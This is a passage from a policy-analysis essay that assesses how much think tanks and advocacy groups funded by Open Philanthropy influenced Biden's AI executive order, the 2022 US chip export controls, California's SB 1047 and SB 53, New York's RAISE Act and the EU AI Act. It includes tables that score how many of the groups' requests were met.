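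The evidence best supports a modest role for RAND in the reporting rules. Officials would probably have dealt with most of the same subjects without it. RAND may well have affected the details, perhaps including the 10²⁶ threshold and the use of the Defense Production Act, since a White House in a hurry would have valued ready-made text. Comparing the order with the recommendations of the other two witnesses at Alstott's hearing could provide better evidence. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists them as Gregory Allen, who directed a center on AI and advanced technologies, and CSET's Dewey Murdick. If Allen's recommendations matched the order as well as Alstott's did, the match would be weak evidence of RAND's influence in particular.

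### Reporting without licensing

RAND looks much less successful when the order is compared with what its staff wanted in the spring, a comparison Cruz did not make. Alstott's April plan was for licensing, and Matheny was still recommending licenses to Congress in June. If the unsigned document is a fair guide to Alstott's plan, the plan included licenses at the hardware, training and release stages. The order required reports at only the first two stages and created no licenses.

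Biden might have stopped at reporting even if he had agreed with RAND about everything, because of legal limits the document itself describes. It says that the president could use existing law to track AI hardware and probably training, but that existing powers could not robustly support the whole system it proposed. It recommended that Congress create clear new authority to license, with criminal penalties. The White House acted on the part for which it had a usable law, and Congress did not act on the rest.

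Still, however much influence RAND had, it was over the milder half of its program, the duty to report. Raji's objection to licensing applies much less to this duty, which takes some staff time but lets a company continue without approval.

### What the rules changed before Trump revoked them

Commerce's 90-day deadline was January 28, 2024. The next day, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety test results and other information. Commerce also proposed the cloud rule that month, and in September 2024 it proposed permanently requiring developers and cluster owners to report every quarter. Neither rule was final when Biden left office.

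President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to review everything they had done under it. The duty to report had lasted just under a year. Few if any of the models that companies released in that time had used 10²⁶ operations, so the reports mostly concerned plans and models still in development. The reports were confidential, so it is hard to tell whether they led any company to delay a model or fix a flaw. Leading developers had already promised in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks, so the main change under the order was that the government could require the information.

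The DNA screening rules lasted longer. The White House science office published its framework in April 2024, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it instead of dropping it. The government already had its own guidance in this area, and Nevo's center was doing research in it.

Testing advanced models before release also returned under Trump, on a voluntary basis. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, his administration's new name for Biden's AI Safety Institute, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026).

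On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security. Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way (2026) complained that presidents had built up and torn down the rules for advanced models several times since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen". Trump's order told agencies to evaluate AI's advanced cyber abilities and to create a clearinghouse for information about vulnerabilities (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). The clearinghouse is closer to the safe harbor that Alstott requested in 2023 than anything in section 4 of Biden's order is. By Cruz's method of matching texts, RAND would also get credit for part of Trump's order.

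## The Georgetown think tank and the 2022 chip export controls

Several staff members of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank launched with Open Philanthropy funding, joined the Biden administration and helped plan the October 2022 controls on US chip exports to China. RAND's staff, by contrast, advised on Biden's AI order from outside the government.

### What the controls restricted

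On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it much harder for China to buy the chips that train advanced AI and the equipment that makes advanced chips. In *A Seismic Shift*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this the most expansive export control action in decades.

Companies needed a license to sell any buyer in China, civilian or military, a chip above a set performance level or a computer containing one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would review applications with a presumption of denial. The limits covered Nvidia's leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100. BIS expected about 1,600 more license applications a year, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

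The equipment limits depended on what a factory in China made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the thresholds in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). For logic chips, which do calculations, the limit was 16 or 14 nanometers. These numbers label generations of chips, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and leading factories elsewhere had already reached 5 nanometers. Memory chips had their own thresholds. BIS would review license applications for Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial and decide case by case for those owned by multinational companies. American citizens and permanent residents also needed a license to help an advanced Chinese factory.

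BIS extended the chip limits to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced chip factory uses American technology, so the rule barred Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, from supplying China with restricted chips, no matter who designed them.

### From CSET to the White House

CSET's main author on this subject was Saif Khan, a technology lawyer with degrees in physics. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) described the controls then in force. In January 2021 he published a survey of the chip supply chain and a companion policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). In the brief, Khan argued that China was spending $15 billion a year on chip subsidies but still depended on machines made only in the United States and a few allied countries. He argued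 that if those countries withheld the machines, China would have to keep importing advanced chips, and those countries could then decide who got them.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to CSET, he led the national security work of the White House science office while also coordinating technology policy for the National Security Council (NSC). Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, became the NSC's senior director for technology, and Khan became a director there.

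Matheny also hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The hiring records come from a Freedom of Information Act request described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan was on loan from Georgetown, which kept paying his salary and benefits while the government reimbursed it each month. If the reimbursement was complete, Open Philanthropy's grants did not fund his time in the White House.

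Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET do not show that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. The records show how he got the job and who paid him. They don't show that he wrote any particular part of the chip rule, although the Examiner quotes Semafor calling him one of the rule's key architects.

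The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives the fullest account of the planning, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. As early as the presidential transition, the CSET alumni had instructions to work on equipment controls. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan backed them, and the plan grew to cover AI chips. Several former officials named Chhabra as a key architect because he secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Biden approved the controls by early 2022, before Matheny left.

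Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire that CSET and the National Security Commission on AI were the two most influential outside institutions. His opinion carries some weight because he works for a competing think tank. But the two bodies overlapped, since Matheny was one of the commission's 15 members, so listing both partly counts the same people twice. Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, also joined the administration.

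### Khan's brief and the rule

The table compares Khan's main recommendations with the October 2022 rule.

| Subject | Khan's brief, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for Chinese-owned factories | Presume denial; 16 nanometers among the possible cutoffs | Presumed denial; cutoff for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers | Yes |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Could exempt existing ones that obey the controls | Case-by-case licenses | Mostly |
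| Advanced chips | Deny to the military, supercomputing centers and human rights violators; sell freely for civilian use | Presumed denial for the whole country | No |
| Chips made abroad with American tools | Use the foreign direct product rule narrowly, if allies won't cooperate | Used it for the whole country | Partly |
| Allies | Act with the other producing countries or not at all | Acted alone | No |
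| Cloud computing | Check large purchases | No provision | No |

The equipment controls matched a specific policy that Khan wanted. He had complained that licensing officers usually approved applications when they judged them one by one, and BIS switched to a presumption of denial.

On chips, the rule did roughly the opposite of what Khan had advised. He had warned that broad limits could "severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry", because private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He wanted to block particular users, but the government chose to block everyone while he was working at the NSC. In 2025 he told The Wire that letting China buy unlimited numbers of a slowed-down version of Nvidia's next chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". Either he had changed his mind or he thought AI had changed the stakes. His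 2025 comments could give the false impression that CSET's brief had proposed the chip ban.

The comparison on allies is less clear-cut. Khan thought that if the United States restricted its own equipment makers, it would have "skin in the game" and the Dutch and Japanese would be more likely to follow. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, used the same phrase in October 2022 to explain why the administration had gone first. The phrase is common, so his using it is weak evidence of Khan's influence, but the reasoning is similar. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow.

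The brief also suggested tracking sales of AI chips and cutting off anyone who was developing AI unsafely, a proposal much closer to Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophe. BIS did not adopt it, and justified the rule by citing China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance.

### The policy Biden inherited

Biden's officials may instead have extended a policy that began under the first Trump administration. In 2018 that administration imposed chip controls on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, according to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, whose members need a license to receive American goods. Suppliers avoided the restriction by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. It also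 listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales by ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's license to ship its best machines to China.

Some of the policy predates the Trump administration. The October 2022 rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations that were already on the Entity List. The Obama administration had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear weapons work. The Trump administration added five more in June 2019, and the Biden administration added seven in April 2021.

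In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire described the 2022 controls as an extension of the Huawei measure. He said Trump's officials had stopped one company from getting any chips, while Biden's stopped a whole country from getting certain chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise concluded that Biden's team built on earlier efforts and made them systematic. Carnegie interviewed 33 former Biden officials and acknowledged that some of them might exaggerate their own part. Carnegie thanks McGuire in its acknowledgments and The Wire quotes him, so those two accounts aren't fully independent.

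Other organizations also wanted allied controls. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, called for allies to protect chip technology together four months before Khan's brief appeared. Members of both parties in Congress praised the 2022 rule, and Republicans asked for further restrictions. The evidence about defense officials comes mostly from 2023, when Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip nearly as good as those it could already buy. The White House and three other agencies refused, presumably Defense, Energy and State, the departments whose cooperation Chhabra had secured. This suggests the Pentagon favored strict limits, but not that it had asked for them before 2021.

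### What each explanation predicts

Strategic rivalry would lead the United States to tighten its controls again, reuse the foreign direct product rule and act without allies if necessary. It also helps explain the timing. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles into the waters around the island, and a former official told The Wire that this made the controls more urgent. But the plan was already well advanced. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the measure being prepared for China shouldn't be used against Russia too.

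CSET's papers predict the equipment rules much better than the chip rules. Someone relying on them would have expected the equipment rules' presumption of denial and easier treatment of multinationals' factories, but would also have expected sales of AI chips to Chinese companies to continue.

The ban on AI chips is easier to explain by what the officials believed about AI. A government worried only about Chinese weapons laboratories could have kept blacklisting them one at a time. McGuire said the administration's theory was that AI would keep improving rapidly as developers used more computing power. Some of his colleagues were certain of this and he thought it a strong possibility, but they all judged the controls worthwhile either way. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him, pointed out that few people outside the AI companies were confident in 2022 that AI would keep improving this way.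 The rule came out almost two months before ChatGPT.

These officials could have reached that view without being longtermists. The congressionally created AI commission had also recommended export controls, and a national security official who believes AI will be powerful would want to stay ahead for that reason alone.

### The controls since 2022

Nvidia responded to the rule by designing slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. According to CSIS (2025), BIS found that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS banned their export to China in October 2023 and restricted advanced memory chips in December 2024. Nvidia's sales in China still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, rather than collapsing as Khan had feared, although China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13%.

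In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule to control sales of AI chips worldwide. Officials feared that China was buying chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called for the rule's removal in May 2025, and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. McGuire said in 2026 that the government had merely stopped enforcing the rule, which was still "technically on the books". Both accounts could be right if Commerce announced the repeal but never formally completed it.

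After describing Buchanan's part in restricting chip exports, the Examiner wrongly said that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". Commerce rescinded the diffusion rule, but the October 2022 controls remained in force, and Trump's AI plan of July 2025 proposed adding to them.

The government changed which chips it was willing to license. In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200. When he spoke in 2026, McGuire thought no H200s had reached China yet, though he expected some would.

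The Examiner also suggested that CSET's alumni had pursued policies that Anthropic wanted. Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls, and Chhabra now runs the company's national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. But Khan published his equipment recommendations in January 2021, when Anthropic was just starting. Chhabra's later job is a reason to look for a conflict of interest, but weak evidence about his motives in 2021.

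### People, papers or rivalry

The change of government in January 2025 is a rough test of how much the controls depended on particular officials. Rivalry with China continued, but Biden's officials were gone, and Trump closed the NSC directorate that had planned the controls. His administration then loosened the limits on chips but kept those on chipmaking equipment, which it tightened in August 2025 for the Chinese factories of Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel. This fits the view that the equipment controls had broad support, while the chip ban depended more on the people in charge. The test is imperfect because Trump also wanted a trade deal, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could now appeal to him directly.

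Rivalry with China was probably the main reason the United States adopted new controls of some kind. Without CSET's alumni, Biden would very likely still have tightened the limits on equipment, but he would have been much less likely to bar the best AI chips from all of China in 2022. The alumni probably had their largest influence on that decision. CSET's papers mattered less as a source of the rule's text than as preparation for the people who took government jobs.

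Open Philanthropy's money had less influence than the people it had supported. Matheny had already run a research agency for American intelligence, and Buchanan was a Georgetown professor, so both might have reached the White House anyway. The case that the grants made a difference is strongest for Khan. He had been a lawyer at technology companies, including Hewlett-Packard, according to his ARLIS biography. His work at CSET probably made him an obvious choice to work on chip controls.

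The most useful documents would be the options paper on which Biden approved the controls, its first draft, and the instructions given during the transition. Officials started with equipment and added AI chips later, so the drafts should show who proposed the addition and which departments already wanted it. CSET's alumni mostly carried out a policy that others had chosen if the chip ban began with Sullivan or the Pentagon, but they deserve much of the credit or blame if it began with Khan, Buchanan or Chhabra. NSC papers are presidential records, which the public cannot request until five years after a president leaves office, or January 2030 for Biden's. The government can withhold classified papers for longer.

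## Requests and results in state and European AI laws

The White House papers on chip controls will stay closed for years, but California's legislature publishes much of the equivalent material while a bill is under consideration, including successive drafts, lists of supporters and opponents, and committee analyses that quote lobbyists' letters. Researchers can therefore measure preference attainment, or how closely the outcome matches what a group wanted, for each provision. Records in New York and the European Union allow similar measurements in less detail.

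### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill alongside its author, and this one had three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. The other two had different priorities. Encode Justice organized young people around AI policy, and Economic Security California Action campaigned against the concentration of corporate power.

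The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order, and later models of similar ability. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) set out the main duties in its April analysis:

- Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that could not rule them out had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down.
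- It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- It had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported violations.
- Cloud companies had to check the identity and purpose of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance and review companies' certificates. Courts could fine a developer 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Two provisions on competition would create a public computing cluster called CalCompute and require developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

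The Future of Life Institute supported the bill and asked for four changes. It wanted independent audits of companies' compliance, or else state audits. It wanted to drop the rule that cyberattacks and crimes committed by an AI system counted only if they caused at least $500 million in damage. It wanted property damage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to count, not only mass casualties. Finally, it asked for limits on private donors to CalCompute, because dependence on large technology companies could lead to regulatory capture.

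The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the California Legislature sent it to the governor, included the audits, requiring one every year from January 2026. It kept the $500 million damage threshold but also counted harms that caused mass casualties. Harm from weapons still counted only if it caused mass casualties. Even the audits are uncertain evidence of influence, because the committee had itself suggested outside auditing before quoting the institute in support.

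The committee listed 41 supporters, including Redwood Research, several student AI safety groups, small technology companies and a council of iron workers. It listed nine opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that the bill required a developer to find a model safe before training it, which the developer could not do without training it. The committee replied that the developer only had to decide whether it could make that finding. If it couldn't, it could still train the model under safeguards.

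### The August amendments and the veto

In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and the state to step in only if a company had no plan or lied about its plan, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. Anthropic also asked the legislature to delete the Frontier Model Division, the cloud checks and the pricing rule, and to narrow whistleblower protections.

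Wiener accepted some of this in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes the changes. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its most important duties to an existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board. They limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, removed the penalty of perjury and dropped the pricing rule. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against it. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, so courts would have known how to apply it.

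On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The new text kept the cloud checks and the 72-hour deadline. The same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. According to ThePrint, Google and Meta also objected, and Meta argued that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. The trade group NetChoice (2024) called the harms theoretical because nobody had ever used such a model to cause mass casualties. A letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still described substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

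Supporters argued that the bill asked for little. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it contained no licensing. A year after RAND's staff had asked Congress for licenses, the bill's best-known scientific supporters were presenting the lack of licensing as a point in its favor. The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

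Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

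The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made the same argument about small models in April. Lobbyists may have supplied the governor's reasoning, or both may have noticed an obvious weakness in measuring danger by computation.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener had by then introduced SB 53, which at first only protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute. In July he added transparency rules based on the experts' report. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

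The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened the bill that month. It added a duty to disclose whether the company could shut a model down, and annual outside audits, which would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. By September the legislature had removed the audits. The committee attributed the removal to opposition. Other concessions cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, ended whistleblower protection for contractors, and required several kinds of incident to be reported only if they caused actual harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

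The remaining bill mostly requires disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the state doesn't prescribe what the plan contains. Any developer above the computing threshold must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies may not make false statements about these risks. The bill also protects employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report dangers to the attorney general.

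The law does not include a release ban, a required shutdown capability, cloud checks or a new regulator. It also creates no liability for harm, a difference from SB 1047 that Wiener emphasized, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Some changes favored the advocates. Property damage from weapons now counts, as the Future of Life Institute had asked. The July draft defined a catastrophe as harm to more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the number of people to 50.

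Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and also ignores whether a model is used in a high-risk setting, which was his main complaint about the earlier bill. It adds a revenue test, so its main duties fall on even fewer companies. His stated objection therefore can't explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. SB 53's lighter burden on companies and the backing of his own expert group are better explanations. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says he gave in to industry over SB 1047.

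Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI (2025) had asked Newsom that August to keep California in line with federal and global standards, and the final text lets the state designate federal rules that meet its conditions. OpenAI and Meta had not endorsed the bill, but they spoke approvingly of it after Newsom signed it. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group had still opposed it, and the Chamber of Commerce had wanted further amendments.

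### New York and the bills of 2026

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, removed the release ban, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

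New York still went further than California in two respects. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047, and the state is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. But the act has no whistleblower protection. It takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it when Hochul signed it, while asking Congress for a national law. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, had already chosen Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target.

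The legislative contest continued in 2026, when Illinois had its own bill, SB 315. In California, much of the debate was about audits, a request that had failed there twice. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had added audits to SB 53, wrote AB 1405 to require AI auditors to enroll with the state and meet standards of conduct. The bill would create the conditions for an audit requirement but would not itself require developers to hire auditors.

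As first drafted in 2025, SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over harm. The bill's main backer was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Supporters hoped the legal protection would get companies to accept outside scrutiny voluntarily. However, certifiers could compete for clients by being lenient, and victims would then find it harder to sue. Groups that want audits could reasonably support or oppose such a bill, so it is a poor candidate for scoring.

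### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The Future of Life Institute asked the EU to cover these models that summer, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

In November 2021, a compromise text from Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, largely exempted general-purpose systems from the EU's AI Act. France reversed this in 2022 and proposed applying some of the duties for high-risk systems to them. OpenAI lobbied against the proposal, telling EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. On December 6, 2022, the member states agreed on a common position that covered general-purpose systems but left the Commission to settle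 the details later.

ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, too late to have caused that position. ChatGPT had much more effect on the European Parliament, which in June 2023 voted for separate duties on the developers of foundation models, including risk assessment and testing with independent experts. By then many others besides the institute were trying to influence the law. That April, more than 50 researchers and advocates, including Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of longtermism, had urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. Executives of more than 150 European companies, including Airbus and Siemens, warned that Parliament's text would harm Europe's competitiveness.

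In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on these models with codes of conduct written by the companies themselves. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. The institute campaigned against the change. In December negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

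The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The thresholds in California and New York are ten times higher, so the EU covers models that those states do not. A company can argue that a model above the EU threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Developers' duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

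The institute asked first, but ChatGPT gave many other people a reason to want the same thing. The institute may have had more influence in November 2023, when the binding rules were in danger. Even then, Parliament had its own reason to defend them, since it had voted for such rules by a large majority.

### An attainment rate

For the states, the table below uses ten requests from the spring of 2024, before the outcome of any of the bills was known. Seven are safety provisions in the version of SB 1047 that its sponsors first backed, and three are changes the Future of Life Institute wanted. The table leaves out CalCompute and the pricing rule, which concerned competition. It applies the same ten requests to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, on the assumption that the groups still wanted the same things in 2025.

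For the EU, the table covers the institute's two requests about the Act and three that it made to governments generally in April 2023: outside audits, a capable AI agency and control over access to large amounts of computing power. The table includes only proposals decided by the end of 2025. "Yes" means that the final law did roughly what the groups asked. "Weak" means that it addressed the subject but reduced the request to disclosure, looser reporting or an optional check.

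| Request | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan that must meet a legal standard | No | Weak | Weak | Not scored |
| Fast reports of safety incidents | No | Weak | Yes | Not scored |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | No | Not scored |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | No | No | No | Not scored |
| Ability to shut a model down | No | No | No | Not scored |
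| Checks on buyers of large amounts of computing | No | No | No | No |
| Dedicated regulator | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | No | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| No minimum damage for cyberattacks and crimes | No | No | No | Not scored |
| Property damage from weapons counts | No | Yes | Yes | Not scored |
| Rules cover general-purpose models | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Yes |
| Binding duties instead of voluntary codes | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Yes |
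| **Yes** | **0 of 10** | **2 of 10** | **3 of 10** | **3 of 5** |
| **Yes or weak** | **0 of 10** | **5 of 10** | **5 of 10** | **4 of 5** |

The groups fully got 8 of their 35 requests, an attainment rate of 23%. Counting the weak versions as successes raises the rate to 14 of 35, or 40%. Adding the institute's failed call for a six-month pause in AI training lowers the rates to 22% and 39%.

The veto has a large effect on these figures. SB 1047 contained seven of the ten requests in full when it reached Newsom, and his veto reduced the score to zero. SB 53 was in effect a second attempt, so it is also reasonable to score California's requests once, by their final outcome. That leaves 25 requests and raises the rates to 32% and 56%. Depending on the scoring method, it is accurate to report that these groups got more than half of what they wanted or less than a quarter.

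Whether weak rules count as successes matters most for audits. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, so the groups partly succeeded on audits under the looser count. But a company can comply by disclosing that no outsider took part, and the legislature had deleted the bill's audit requirement only weeks before. In the EU, the Commission can order its own evaluation, but companies otherwise test their own models.

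The rate also counts all requests equally, although they differ in importance. Counting property damage from weapons only changes a definition, while a release ban could keep a product off the market. Four of the ten state requests would have restricted what companies can do or let outsiders check it: the release ban, the shutdown capability, the cloud checks and the audits. Across the three state bills, the groups made those four requests twelve times and never got one in full. They did best with requests that give the government information or someone to receive it.

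### Why advocates and large developers both supported the result

Suppose the strictness of a state's AI law is scored from 0 (no law) to 100 (everything the sponsors of SB 1047 wanted). Advocates want 100, a developer wants 40, and a trade association wants 0. Compared with no law, a final law that scores 30 is 30 points closer to what the advocates and the developer each want, and 30 points further from what the trade association wants. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits SB 53, where Anthropic was in the developer's position and Chamber of Progress was in the trade association's.

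A disclosure law costs a company little if it already does what the law requires. Anthropic wrote in its July 2024 letter that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others already had safety frameworks, and that 16 companies had promised in Seoul that May to publish one. Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to put such voluntary promises into law and create a "level playing field" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). A company that keeps its promises benefits because rivals can no longer save money by breaking theirs. Advocates gain an enforceable duty to tell the truth and a law that later legislatures can tighten. CalCompute gave Economic Security California Action another reason to be pleased, and its director, Teri Olle, put it first in the group's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025).

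SB 53 came close to what one large developer, Anthropic, wanted. Anthropic's July 2024 letter requested six main changes to SB 1047, and SB 53 fully met four of them. It largely limits enforcement to companies' publications, honesty and compliance with their own plans, and it has no Frontier Model Division, no pricing rule and no cloud checks. It partly met another request by narrowing whistleblower protections. It also adopted smaller requests, such as a 15-day deadline for incident reports and an exemption for lawful federal activity. SB 53 therefore fully met 67% of Anthropic's main requests, compared with 20% of the ten requests in the table.

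This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's influence. Three of the four changes were deletions, and SB 53 was a new bill, so any short bill would have satisfied those three requests. Newsom's veto had also made a shorter bill likely whatever Anthropic said. In its sixth request, Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates, asked for a stricter law than the one that passed. It wanted companies with poor safety plans to share liability for a catastrophe, which SB 53 does not require. Anthropic warned Newsom in August 2024 that under transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval.

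OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047, which is hard to explain if they expected it to protect them from new competitors. Chamber of Progress, which large technology companies fund, argued that the bill's special treatment of models built on existing ones would entrench the largest developers. SB 53 gives those developers even less protection. A start-up that trains a very large model but earns less than $500 million a year has to publish a short report, while its largest competitors must publish and follow a full plan and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

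The evidence better supports a different version of the charge, that the companies kept the rules from costing them much. Between July and September 2025, California's legislature responded to opposition by removing audits and protections for contractors and cutting the maximum fine by 90%. The new maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties. SB 1047 as first drafted would have fined a developer $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million. If large developers captured anything in California, the evidence is in the provisions the legislature removed, most of which the longtermist-funded groups had wanted to keep.

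## Telling influence from independent agreement

By the time Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic, the governor's expert panel and longtermist-funded groups all wanted large developers to publish their safety plans. Influence could explain that agreement, but so could several other things.

The simplest alternative to influence is independent convergence, in which officials arrive at the same policy as longtermist-funded organizations for their own reasons. For example, an intelligence officer who has never heard of effective altruism may want the government to test AI models because she expects foreign hackers to use them.

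A common cause is harder to spot. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew the attention of donors, senators and scientists to AI within months. AI safety grants and AI bills might both have increased even if grantees and senators had never been in contact.

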